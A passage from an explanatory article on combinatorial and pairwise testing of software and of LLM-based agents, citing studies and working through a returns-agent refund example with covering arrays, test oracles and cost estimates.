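NIST's method of counting doesn't resolve this criticism, because Kuhn and Reilly counted conditions after each failure, when someone already knew what had triggered it. A tester has to list the conditions beforehand. Kuhn and Reilly recognized this difficulty and found that it was worse for the browser than for the server. The same condition often appeared in several server bugs, so a tester who had thought of it could have found several faults, whereas almost every browser condition was unique to one bug. Although 95% of the browser's failures required no more than three conditions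 each, listing all of those conditions in advance would have been very hard.

Even a failure that depends on one condition can escape a tester in this way. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its software failed to convert a number correctly. The failure required only a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4's. A tester who took test velocities from Ariane 4's flights could have covered every pair, triple and group of six without triggering it.

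The share of bugs detected by testing all single values and pairs of values can vary within one project. NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft used planning software to decide what to do without help from people on the ground. Kuhn and Reilly report that these tests detected 88% of the bugs that made plans incorrect or prevented the software from finding a plan, but only half of the bugs in the connection between the planning engine and the rest of the system.

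Czerwonka, in *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, measured how much of a program's code such tests reach. He used four small tools that come with Windows 7, and generated 100 different sets of tests for each group size from one to five. For a tool that compares two files, his list contained every option that a user can type. These are the median results:

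| Group size covered | Tests | Share of the code's branches reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 61.4% |
| 2 | 81 | 67.8% |
| 3 | 405 | 68.0% |
| 4 | 1,250 | 68.1% |
| 5 | 3,607 | 68.1% |

A branch is one of the paths that a program can take after a decision. Testing groups of five conditions instead of pairs took 45 times as many tests and reached almost no new branches. Nearly a third of the branches were still not reached, presumably because they depend on something other than the options and files on the list. For this tool, adding a new condition would probably have helped more than covering larger groups of the old ones.

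However, a test can run a branch without exposing its faults. The code for refunds might run in every test but give a wrong amount only when three particular conditions occur together, so testing larger combinations can reveal new failures even when it reaches no new code.

Defenders of combinatorial testing accept most of this criticism. Kuhn and Reilly say the method gives a high level of assurance only if the list of values is complete. The criticism also applies to other ways of choosing combinations, because random tests drawn from a list with a missing condition will miss the same failures.

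### Random tests from the same list

Several studies have found that random tests do nearly as well as the same number of designed ones, while others have found a clear advantage for designed tests. Halin and colleagues could compare the two precisely, because they knew all six of JHipster's faults:

| Configurations tested | What the designed set covers | Faults found by the designed set | Average found by random sets |
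|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Single options | 2 | 2.18 |
| 41 | Pairs | 5 | 4.49 |
| 126 | Triples | 6 | 5.28 |
| 374 | Groups of four | 6 | 5.58 |

The designed sets were slightly better from 41 configurations upwards. They found every fault they were meant to find, and the set for triples also found the four-condition fault. This was to be expected, because that fault affected 5.6% of all configurations, so almost any 126 of them would have included it.

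The fault involving MongoDB and social networks was harder to find at random, although it needed only two conditions. It affected 128 configurations, about 0.5% of the total, and a random set of 126 configurations has a 54% chance of missing all of them. A set that covers every pair of options must include at least one. Random tests are therefore weakest when the faulty combination appears in a small share of the possible tests. That share depends on the number of conditions, how many alternatives each one has, and which combinations the program allows.

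Kuhn and colleagues measured the effect of having more alternatives. They generated covering arrays with ACTS, NIST's free program, and compared them with random tests:

| | Designed tests | Covered by the same number of random tests | Random tests needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yes/no conditions, pairs | 12 | 97% | 23 |
| 20 yes/no conditions, triples | 27 | 97% | 70 |
| 10 conditions with ten values each, pairs | 172 | 82% | 808 |
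| 10 conditions with ten values each, triples | 2,367 | 91% | 11,690 |

A tester loses little by choosing tests at random when each condition is yes/no. But when each condition has ten possible values, random tests leave almost a fifth of the pairs of values uncovered, and covering the rest takes nearly five times as many tests.

Small gaps in coverage also add up when a program has several faults. If random tests cover 97% of pairs and the program has ten independent two-condition faults, the chance that the tests trigger all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

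Random tests can cover more combinations of three or more conditions than a pairwise set of the same size. In one example from the guide by Kuhn and colleagues, a pairwise set covered 43% of four-way combinations and 22% of five-way combinations, while the same number of random tests covered 50% and 31%. Making a pairwise set as small as possible can leave less variety in these larger combinations. Kuhn and colleagues suggest this may be why pairwise tests detected slightly less than random tests in one comparison. They add that a longer, less efficient covering array may find more failures than the shortest one.

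For large lists, Kuhn and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. The tester generates random tests, which takes almost no effort, then measures which combinations they cover and adds tests for the missing ones.

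## Does combinatorial testing work on agents built on language models?

Pairwise testing is certain to trigger every failure that needs two conditions only if four assumptions hold:

- The tester can list the conditions and give each one a few values.
- The same test always gives the same result.
- Whether the program fails depends on a few of the listed conditions and on nothing else.
- Someone can tell whether each result is correct.

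All four are weaker for agents than for ordinary software, but some are much weaker than others, and testers can partly compensate with little effort. Nobody appears to have run a covering array on an agent and measured what share of its interaction failures the tests found, so most of the evidence comes from related systems.

### Listing the conditions

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* argues that agents undermine established testing methods. It collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from defence organisations, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and argues that agents weaken all eight. The methods it discusses include combinatorial designs, which require inputs that stay the same long enough for a tester to list them.

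In one of their examples, an agent that assigns military units proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other moves the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. A tester whose list contains the condition "unit reassigned" would treat both as the same case and might try only the harmless one.

Agents also gather some of their own input. An agent looking for a missing parcel might check the courier's page in one run and the customer's old emails in another, and the tester may have written neither. If splitting the shipment also changes where the agent looks, the tester can't easily tell whether a failure came from the split or from what the agent read.

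*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, describes a similar problem with instructions. Whether an agent has met a requirement such as "escalate appropriately" depends on the context and the whole conversation, so the requirement is hard to represent as a column with two or three values.

But much of what an agent deals with is discrete. The tool that issues a refund takes an order number, an amount and a currency. An account is open or closed, an item has shipped or hasn't, and a policy has a finite number of clauses. The military paper acknowledges that testers can limit the scenarios and the available tools, even if they can't control everything the agent reads. The researchers ran no experiments, so the paper's argument is mostly an inference from how agents and test methods work.

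*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) shows that a language model can list requirements from a company's policies. The model extracted 30 requirements each for a simulated airline and a simulated retailer, then wrote three scenarios for every requirement, or 90 per company. These scenarios cover requirements one at a time, but a tester could use each company's 30 requirements as the columns of a covering array. If each is a yes/no condition and all of them can occur together, eight tests would cover every pair.

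The conditions to combine can include how a customer speaks. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested assistants, including one from BMW, that recommend restaurants and other places to drivers. They described each request by 13 features, some about content, such as the cuisine and minimum rating, and others about style, such as politeness, slang and filler words. A language model then turned each combination of values into a sentence.

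That last step adds a new source of error. When two experts checked 50 of the generated sentences, they judged 93.5% valid on average. If a sentence leaves out a required condition, the table still lists the pair as covered even though no test included it.

### A pass can be luck

Setting the temperature to zero can reduce the variation between an agent's runs, but some models don't allow it, including the agent model in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*.

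Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*) measured the problem in a system of agents that obtains datasets from other organisations. Each provider restricts its data by the user's location, budget, purpose and type of organisation. The agents have to find a provider whose conditions the user meets, or refuse the request if there isn't one.

The researchers combined five scenarios, four levels of task complexity and three styles of request into 60 configurations, and ran each one ten times. The system succeeded in 88.7% of the 600 runs, but 23 configurations succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A tester who ran each of those 23 once would have recorded a pass or a fail by chance.

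The number of runs a test needs depends on the failure rate. If a combination fails 20% of the time, it passes all n independent runs with probability 0.8^n. This falls below 5% at n = 14, so 14 runs give more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The eight pairwise tests for the shop's 20 conditions then require 8 × 14 = 112 runs.

| How often the combination fails | Runs of each test for a 95% chance of a failure | Total for 8 tests (all pairs) | Total for 69 tests (all triples) |
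|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 8 | 69 |
| 50% | 5 | 40 | 345 |
| 20% | 14 | 112 | 966 |
| 5% | 59 | 472 | 4,071 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,392 | 20,631 |

At the 44 cents per run assumed earlier, 112 runs cost about $49 and the largest number of runs costs about $9,100. Randomness therefore makes combinatorial testing more expensive but still affordable.

It is a bigger problem for interpreting failures. A designed test for the shop contains about ten complications, so an agent with a separate 3% chance of getting each one wrong will fail 26% of such tests. Over 14 runs, each test has a 99% chance of failing at least once. All eight tests would probably fail at least once, whether or not any two conditions interact.

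The tester therefore has to compare failure rates instead of looking for a single failure. If one pair of conditions adds its own 20% chance of failure, a test that contains the pair will fail 41% of the time instead of 26%. Telling those rates apart takes about 75 runs of each test, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of missing a real difference. Eight tests would take 600 runs and cost $264.

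### Wording, content and history

Grunewald and colleagues found that the agents succeeded on 98% of requests written in a technical style and 96% of those in an expert style, but only 72% of those in a casual style.

However, the styles differed in content as well as tone. One technical request specified the dataset, a budget of zero and the purpose of the download. Its casual version asked for "those digit pics" and didn't mention a budget or a purpose. The agents had to ask for the missing details, and a script gave the same prepared answer every time. When that answer was too vague, the agents gave up. Grunewald and colleagues acknowledge that a real person would probably have explained further, so the 72% is partly a result of the test set-up. The experiment also used one small open model.

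Several researchers have used combinatorial methods to test how wording affects language models. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel and Leithner replaced words in yes/no questions with synonyms. They treated each replaceable word as a condition and its synonyms as the values, then used a pairwise table to choose which synonyms appeared together. They showed that the method can run automatically on two early models, T5 and LLaMa.

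Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, did something similar with the order of answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders. The researchers used six, chosen so that any three answers appear in every possible order relative to one another. Six is the minimum, because three answers have six possible orders and each test can show only one.

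One study used covering arrays to reorder questions from eight subjects and tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. For some questions, the model answered at least half of the reordered versions differently from the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how sensitive current models are, but it shows that covering arrays can be used to test order as well as values.

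Testers can only vary the features they think of, though. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) filled question templates with different values, such as people's names, and found that the models' failures clustered on a small share of the values. The pattern persisted when the researchers sampled more answers to each question, so it wasn't just random variation. This supports the assumption that failures depend on a few things, but someone listing the conditions of an arithmetic problem probably wouldn't include the name of the person in it.

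An agent's history causes a similar problem, because its past actions and notes can affect how it handles a new request. Testers can limit this by restoring the same starting point before each run, as Grunewald and colleagues did with the user's identity and credentials. Testers can also list important histories as conditions, such as "customer has already received a partial refund". Neither step covers everything a deployed agent may accumulate over months.

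### Deciding which results are correct

When a test changes only the wording, the answer should stay the same, so the tester can treat any change as suspicious without knowing the right answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues took this approach and counted a model as robust if it gave the same answer every time, even a wrong one.

The shortcut doesn't work for the conditions of a return, because those are supposed to change the answer. An expired promotion can make an otherwise correct refund wrong, so the tester needs to know the correct refund amount for each combination.

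Many testers use another language model to judge the results. Sorokin and colleagues compared such judges with human ratings, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a judge that finds every failure and raises no false alarms. Their chosen judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.79 on safety questions and 0.71 on the drivers' requests. Newer models may well do better, but in a table of eight tests, one wrong judgment can hide a failure or report one that didn't happen.

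Agents are easier to check than chatbots that only write text, because their actions leave records. A program can check the records for a refund of 52.80 dollars without interpreting what the agent wrote. In a second experiment, Grunewald and colleagues examined 330 runs in which the system should have refused access to the data. A checking agent, itself a language model, wrongly reported success in three of them, but the system's logs showed that no data had been transferred.

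However, correct results don't prove that every part of the system works. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents with deliberately introduced faults, using a language model as the judge. The tests detected an average of 28 out of 32 agents with faulty instructions, but only 17 out of 29 with faulty tools. Many of the missed faults were in the retail tests, where the agent often ignored a wrong value from a tool and worked out the right one from the conversation. The same fault might still cause a failure when the conversation doesn't contain the right value.

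### The closest direct trial

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is the closest to a direct trial of covering arrays on this kind of model. Wan and Wang tested models that answer questions about pictures. They ran every combination on their list, so they knew which failures each smaller set of tests would have missed.

They changed the picture in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the question in five ways (typing errors, neighbouring keys, misread characters, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters), each at four strengths. That gives 20 changed pictures and 20 changed questions, which can be paired in 20 × 20 = 400 ways. With the 40 single changes and the original, each of the 1,500 questions had 441 versions.

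The changes to the text left important words alone, including numbers, negations and directions. Two people checked 300 changed questions and found that all kept their meaning. The models always output the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness.

Wan and Wang then selected the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original version and after all 40 single changes:

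| Model | Questions that passed every single change | Share of these that failed some combination | Share of their combined tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because each question gives a model 400 chances to fail. When Qwen failed a question at all, it did so in about seven of the 400 combinations. An average over all tests makes the models look more than 99% reliable, although over a quarter of the questions led to at least one failure.

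In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few misread characters. With both changes together, it answered "brown". The model passed all 25 combinations of changes at maximum strength, so testing only the most severe cases would have missed the failure.

Most of these failures were real. Wan and Wang repeated every combined failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% occurred again. When they repeated a matching group of passed tests, fewer than 1% failed. They also reviewed 71 failures that each provided the only evidence against a question, and confirmed 57.

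The researchers next asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice but lost to both other methods. Wan and Wang built 64 different arrays, and starting with the strongest changes beat even the best of them for every model.

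Like a covering array, a set of the 25 strongest combinations includes every kind of picture change with every kind of text change, so the comparison isn't evidence against pairing the conditions. The difference is that the set always uses the maximum strength, while the array uses many of its tests on mild changes so that each strength also appears with everything else. The comparison suggests that covering all values evenly wastes tests when some are known to be harder than others.

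Wan and Wang found the most successful order by counting how often each combination had made the other three models fail on different pictures, then running the combinations with the most failures first. This takes few queries only if those results already exist, since collecting them took more than 300,000. For a team that regularly replaces its model, old results could be a good guide to where the new one will fail.

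Qwen2.5-VL's results were a poor guide to where the newer Qwen3-VL would succeed. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions. Qwen3-VL was more accurate overall, but it failed at least one version of 78 of those questions. For 36 of the 78, it answered the original and every version with a single change correctly, and failed only when changes were combined.

### What this means for the interaction rule

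These results fit the interaction rule in one respect, because two changes together caused many failures that no single change had revealed. But each test included at most one change to the picture and one to the question, so the study can't show how many other failures would need three or four changes.

It also shows that the number of conditions behind a failure depends on how the tester describes them. The pairwise arrays treated each test as having four conditions: the kind of picture change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. Covering every pair of values takes 25 tests. But if a model fails only with blur at strength 1 and misread characters at strength 2, a test must match all four values to trigger the failure. Each array pairs blur with misread characters just once, at one of 16 combinations of strengths, so it usually misses this failure.

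One could instead treat "blur at strength 1" as a single value of a condition called "picture". The same failure then needs only two conditions, so pairwise testing is certain to include it. But each condition now has 20 values, so covering every pair means running all 400 combinations. A claim like "nearly all failures need three conditions or fewer" is therefore useful only if the conditions have few values.

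A bigger difference from ordinary software is that whether a pair of changes caused a failure depended on the question. Blur with neighbouring keys was the worst pair for both Qwen models, but Qwen2.5-VL failed only 4.0% of these combined tests after passing each change alone, and Qwen3-VL failed 2.4%. A covering array relies on one test being enough for each pair. A tester would need about 73 tests of the worst pair, each with a different question, for a 95% chance of seeing Qwen2.5-VL fail at least once.

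Running the same question 73 times wouldn't help, because most of these failures happen either every time or not at all. If an agent's failures follow the same pattern, the shop should use some of its repeated runs to test the same combination with different products, prices and phrasings.

There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to agents. All four models were small (2.7 to 8 billion parameters) and gave short answers without using tools. The changes also made the input harder to read without changing the correct answer. Slightly blurring the picture or slightly garbling the question may leave just enough information to answer, while doing both may leave too little. In the worked return, by contrast, the agent can read everything, but the combination of conditions changes what it should do.

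### Predicting combinations from pairs

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses results from simple tests to predict the results of more complicated ones. The method applies to classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories. Each test applies one combination of changes to a set of examples and records the share that the classifier still classifies correctly.

If the changes act independently, the classifier's accuracy after several of them is the product of its accuracies after each one alone. The researchers test this by comparing the predicted accuracy for pairs of changes with the measured accuracy.

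When it doesn't hold, they train a second, simpler model on the results for single changes and pairs, and use it to predict the results for larger combinations. With three changes at five strengths each, there are 15 tests of single changes, 75 of pairs and 125 of all three. They run tests from the first two groups and use the second model to predict the results of the other 125.

In experiments on five image and language tasks, the predictions for combinations of three and four changes were off by less than 7% in aggregate, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. If large combinations had often caused failures that didn't show up at all in pairs, the predictions should have been much worse. The results are indirect evidence that something like the interaction rule holds in learned systems, but only for gradual changes such as blur and misspellings.

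If accuracy fell from 90% to zero in one of the 125 combinations, the average would drop by only 0.7 percentage points. So although predictions of this kind can estimate how much performance declines as requests get more complicated, they can't rule out a combination that always fails.

### Searching for failures instead

Sorokin and colleagues compared combinatorial testing with *guided search*, which starts with random requests, keeps those that produced the worst answers, and mixes and alters their features to make new requests. They gave guided search the same amount of time as random testing and a method based on four-way combinations.

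Guided search produced failures about 2.5 times as often as the best alternative on the drivers' requests and 2.2 times as often on a set of safety questions. Four-way and random testing performed about equally well.

However, the study counted failing requests, and many of them may have had the same cause. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped the safety failures by similarity, random and four-way testing often covered more groups than guided search did. On GPT-5-Chat, the strongest model in the study, guided search covered the most groups.

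Failures were also common. On the drivers' requests, between 24% and 39% of the guided tests failed, depending on the model, so something like one in ten of the other methods' tests must have failed. Almost any selection of tests will find plenty of failures at that rate. Guided search may do worse when a failure is confined to one rare combination, because it has nothing to follow until it finds a bad result. The study didn't test each feature alone, so it can't show how many of the failures came from combinations.

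### How many conditions does an agent failure need?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many conditions must combine to cause agent failures, as NIST did for ordinary software. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, reports that 67% of failed runs went wrong at two or more of four stages. This figure doesn't test the interaction rule, because it counts the stages where a run failed rather than the conditions that caused the failure. The simulated companies' chatbots failed about as often with two rules as with three, which hints that pairs matter most, but no one has identified which conditions each of those failures required.

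There is also less reason to expect the rule to hold for these agents. In ordinary software, failures need few conditions largely because most decisions in a program depend on only one or two variables. A language model has no such separate decisions, and any word in a long conversation may affect its next action. But the shop's policies and order software do consist of separate rules, so failures caused by a gap between two of those rules should need about as many conditions as failures in ordinary software.

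Counting the conditions that an agent's failure depends on would be feasible. Programmers have long used *delta debugging*, which removes parts of a failing input until every remaining part is needed to cause the failure. *DDOR* (2026) applies it to harmless prompts that language models refuse to answer, to isolate the part that triggers the refusal. A tester could do the same with a product return that an agent gets wrong, removing one complication at a time and recalculating the correct refund after each change.

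With ten complications and up to 14 runs after each removal, analysing one failure would take at most 140 runs, or about $62. Analysing 200 failures, about as many as NIST's researchers read for the browser, would cost roughly $12,000. The tester would have to check that the agent was still making the same mistake each time, because with a 3% background error rate there is a 35% chance of at least one unrelated failure in 14 runs.

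## How can a team build and judge such tests for an agent?

Free programs generate the covering array, so a team testing a returns agent spends most of its effort listing the conditions and working out the correct result for each test.

### Listing the conditions

To list the conditions to test, a team can start with the returns policy, where words such as "if", "unless" and "within" usually mark a condition. The arguments of the agent's tools supply more. For example, a refund tool may take a list of items, an amount and a currency, and the agent could get any of them wrong. Database fields add facts that the customer may not mention, such as the number of parcels. Past cases that were passed to a supervisor are a good source of conditions that nobody thought to put in the policy.

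A short list might look like this:

| Condition | Source | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Items returned | Refund tool | one, several, all |
| Promotion | Order record | none, running, expired |
| Card | Payment record | euro, dollar with the same rate, dollar with a changed rate |
| Parcels | Shipping record | one, several |
| Return window | Policy | open for every parcel, open only for the last, closed |
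| Earlier refund on the order | Past escalations | no, yes |

Testers need to choose the values carefully. If the list had only "euro" and "dollar", a tester might use an exchange rate of 1.10 for both the purchase and the refund. An agent that converts at the wrong day's rate would then still refund the right amount and pass the test.

*BOSQTGEN* (Asif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for software interfaces, the fixed formats in which programs send each other requests. The system first breaks each input into its simplest fields, because a temperature is easier to divide into sensible ranges than a whole weather forecast. A list becomes one field for its length and others for its entries, which is how "items returned" gets its three values in the table. The system then asks a language model to suggest a few groups of values for each field and combines the groups. The resulting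 tests ran 82% of the code on average in five web services, nearly as much as hand-written tests. None of these services was an agent, but an agent's tools have the same kind of interface.

A language model can also draft the whole list. At IWCT 2025, a workshop on combinatorial testing, Deborah Furman, Eitan Farchi and colleagues from IBM presented their first experience with this. The models easily supplied the conditions and values for common testing scenarios, and asking for more use cases helped reveal possible interactions and rules about which values can go together. A team therefore needs less expert knowledge to produce a first draft. But a model that has never seen the shop's escalations can't list conditions that are found only there, so someone who handles returns should still review the draft.

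### Impossible cases

The six conditions have 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 324 combinations. The window can't be open "only for the last parcel" unless there are several parcels, which rules out 54 of these combinations. Qin and colleagues call the conditions, their values and rules like this one the *input parameter model*.

According to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, such rules can come from incompatible components, limits on configurations or design choices. Design choices can change. If the shop ships foreign orders from its warehouse in one parcel by choice, the team should recheck that rule whenever the practice changes.

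*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) separates conflicts that always occur from conflicts that depend on the details. For example, returning every item conflicts with an earlier refund for one of the items, but not with an earlier refund for the delivery fee. A tester who rules out all combinations of a full return and an earlier refund would also exclude the valid case where the refund was for delivery.

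The same benchmark tests each instruction alone on three models and excludes any that they follow less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. The shop should copy only the lower cutoff. If the agent always gets a condition wrong, every test containing that condition will fail and hide anything else the test might have shown, so the team should fix that problem first. Conditions that the agent nearly always handles correctly alone should stay on the list, because interaction failures occur among them.

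### How much a mistake costs

The cost of a mistake can determine how large a group of conditions to cover. Take the shop's 20 yes/no conditions, each present in 5% of 500,000 requests a year, and the earlier assumptions of 150 runs per test at 44 cents each. Suppose that the agent always fails on one particular combination and nobody notices for a year. The last column shows how much each mistake must cost for the tests to pay for themselves:

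| Group size | Tests | Cost of testing | Times the combination occurs in a year | Break-even cost per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $528 | 1,250 | $0.42 |
| 3 | 69 | $4,554 | 62.5 | $73 |
| 4 | 175 | $11,550 | 3.1 | $3,700 |

The agent that refunded 57.60 dollars instead of 52.80 lost the shop 4.80 dollars. A loss of that size clearly justifies pairwise testing, but testing every triple would be worthwhile only if at least 16 triples failed in this way. Sending a refund to a stranger's account or revealing a customer's address could cost thousands of dollars, so it is worth testing every group of four among the conditions involved in those mistakes.

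A team can also leave some conditions out of the combinations. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) has experts decide which conditions to test in combination and which to hold at one value. In its example, a system that summarizes computer code, the tests combine the type of prompt with the settings for generating text. If the experts are already confident about how to use the code's documentation, they fix that choice. Leaving conditions out makes most sense when each test is expensive to build and judge.

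Stopping early is a riskier way to save money. *SeqTG* (2026) ran two common test generators, PICT and Jenny, on 100 random configurations and found that the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. Those pairs come last because they are hard to fit into a test with other new pairs, not because they would do less harm. A team that has to stop at 90% of pairs should first check which ones it would leave untested.

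### Choosing the combinations

A covering array includes even the least likely pairs of conditions, but few of its requests resemble a customer's. It also tests dangerous pairs no more thoroughly than harmless ones.

Levi and Kadar (2025), in *IntellAgent*, choose policies that are likely to come up in the same conversation. A language model extracts the policies from the agent's instructions and rates the difficulty of each. It also scores every pair from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to occur together. The policies and scores form a graph, and the system builds each test by a random walk through it:

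1. Draw a difficulty level at random from a range, with every level equally likely.
2. Pick the first policy at random, with every policy equally likely.
3. Move from the current policy g to another policy h with probability E(g, h) / Σ E(g, k), where E is the score for a pair and the sum covers all of g's neighbours.
4. Stop once the total difficulty of the policies visited exceeds the level drawn in step 1.

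Suppose the level is 8 and the walk starts at partial returns, with a difficulty of 3. The scores for the next step are 8 for expired promotions, 6 for split shipments, 4 for foreign currency and 2 for gifts, so the chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the walk moves to expired promotions, with a difficulty of 4, the total is 7 and it continues. If it then moves to foreign currency, with a difficulty of 2, the total reaches 9 and the walk stops, so the test will involve partial returns, expired promotions and foreign currency.

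Levi and Kadar compared this weighted walk with two simpler ways of choosing the next policy. Their airline example started from a rule about changing a reservation. Giving every policy an equal chance led to unrelated rules about refund times and cabin classes. Always choosing the policy with the highest score led to two more rules about changing reservations. The weighted walk chose one rule about changes and one about cancellations.

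They generated 1,000 tests each for a simulated airline and a simulated retailer, and compared the results with a hand-written benchmark for the same companies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since superseded, each passed 70% of the generated airline tests, compared with 44% and 46% of the hand-written ones. Across six models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for the retailer, so the generated tests separated strong models from weak ones about as well as the hand-written tests did. This doesn't show that the generated tests find interaction failures. Success rates fell as the difficulty level rose, but compounding would also cause that.

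This method rarely tests unlikely pairs of policies. Suppose a shop has 20 policies, and the model scores one pair 1 and every other pair 5. Only about one test in 910 will start with that pair, although longer tests have a few more chances to include it. A pairwise array would include it within the first handful of tests. Levi and Kadar hope to derive the scores from real conversations. That would make the tests more realistic, but rare combinations would probably appear in them even less often, because real frequencies can differ by much more than a factor of ten.

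Liu and colleagues use COPAL, the framework behind the 30 simulated companies, to find rules that conflict. They first check whether two rules can apply to the same believable customer, then whether the rules concern the same content or the same procedure, and only then whether their effects conflict in one of four patterns. In one pattern, for example, one rule permits an action that another delays until the customer has proved who they are. The four patterns covered 95.1% of the 2,464 combinations they accepted while developing the method.

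Yet COPAL's patterns would miss the return in the worked example, because they describe conflicts over what a chatbot may say or do. The rules in that return all permit a refund but conflict over how to calculate the amount and when to start counting days. A shop that uses this method should add a pattern for conflicts between rules that set the same amount or deadline. The method would also miss failures that involve no conflict, such as the airline agents that charged for free bags because the allowance was in a section they hadn't loaded.

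The covering array is the best starting point for testing a returns agent, because it is the only method that doesn't rely on someone guessing which combinations matter. The team can then seed it with pairs of rules that conflict. Weighted sampling is most useful afterwards, for building a separate set of more typical conversations.

### From a row to a test

Each row of the array is only a list of values, so the team has to turn it into a situation that an agent can act on. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that talk to customers by phone, gives each scenario a database, a simulated customer with a goal and a personality, and the state the database should end in. It also gives the customer a decision tree that sets in advance what they will choose if the agent offers alternatives. Without the tree, the correct outcome could differ between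 runs of the same test.

The worked return, written out in this way, could look as follows:

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Row | one item, promotion expired, dollar card with a changed rate, several parcels, window open only for the last parcel, no earlier refund |
| Date | 30 June in every run |
| Order | bought on 20 May: coat 60 euros, shoes 50 euros, bag 40 euros, less 20% |
| Payment | $132.00 by dollar card at 1.10 dollars per euro; the rate on 30 June is 1.20 |
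| Promotion | ended on 31 May |
| Deliveries | coat and shoes on 26 May, bag on 10 June |
| Customer's goal | return the coat and get the money back on the card |
| Customer's answers | gives the order number if asked; says that the coat is unworn and doesn't fit; declines store credit; accepts any amount the agent names |
| Expected final state | one refund of $52.80 to the original card, the coat marked as returned, nothing else changed |

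The date has to stay fixed because the return window closes after 10 July. If the test used the real date, the correct refund would drop to zero on 11 July and a correct agent would start to fail the test. The customer accepts any amount because arguing about a wrong refund would give the agent a second chance and could hide the mistake.

In this example, every defensible answer is a different amount, so the team can also tell from a wrong refund which rule the agent probably used. If two rules give the same amount, the tester should change the prices until the amounts differ.

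A language model can write these details for hundreds of rows. Levi and Kadar's system first writes the situation with placeholders, such as customer U1 and order O1, and then adds matching records to the database. This keeps the story and the data consistent, but someone still has to check the data. In one of their published examples, a green and a blue yoga mat have the same item number. The duplicate number does no harm there, because the customer only wants to change an address and ask about a spouse's order. In a test about exchanging one mat for the other, the agent might not be able to tell them apart.

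Simulated customers make mistakes too. Seven people reviewed 50 of EVA-Bench's conversations and found every customer realistic and faithful to the assigned goal. But in runs with four agents, automatic checks rejected 12.0% of the conversations, almost always because the customer had strayed from the instructions. The system reran those conversations. If the shop skipped such a check and its simulated customers strayed equally often, 14 runs of one test would have an 83% chance of including at least one spoiled conversation. The team might then blame the agent for a refund the customer never asked for.

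Bogavelli and colleagues also vary accents, background noise and the caller's manner separately. They criticise an earlier benchmark for changing accent and personality together, because nobody can then tell which of the two lowered a score. For the same reason, the shop should keep the customer's manner constant while it compares combinations, or treat it as one more condition.

### Deciding what the correct result is

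A short program is the best test oracle for a refund. For the worked return, it calculates 60 × 0.80 × 1.10 = 52.80 dollars and checks that the return window is still open. Its author should work from the policy, not from the code of the agent's refund tool, because a mistake copied from the tool would make the test accept wrong refunds.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* uses only instructions that ordinary code can check. A language model grading the replies might also do worse as the number of instructions grew, which would distort the effect being studied. The benchmark therefore has to leave out requirements about meaning, such as whether an explanation is clear.

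Code can also compare the whole database with the expected final state. EVA-Bench does this with a hash, a short value computed from the data that changes if any of the data does, so an extra refund or a missing record counts as a failure. But an agent can reach the right final state after misstating a fee or skipping a required confirmation. Levi and Kadar found that all the models they tested had trouble with rules about customer consent. The hand-written benchmark could not detect this because it checked only the final database.

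If nobody has written a reference calculation, the team can check a relation that must hold between two runs, a method called *metamorphic testing*. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes several families of relations for agents, including ones based on reordering or slightly altering the input. In the shop, moving the end of the promotion from 31 May to 31 July shouldn't change the refund for the coat. An agent that uses today's prices for the kept items would refund 30 euros with the May date and 48 with the July date, so the team could detect the error without calculating the right amount. Changing today's exchange rate shouldn't change the refund either.

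An agent can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For example, an agent that always converts at today's rate refunds $57.60 whether or not the promotion has ended. The team needs several relations to catch different mistakes, and each one still depends on knowing the policy.

### When a language model marks the reply

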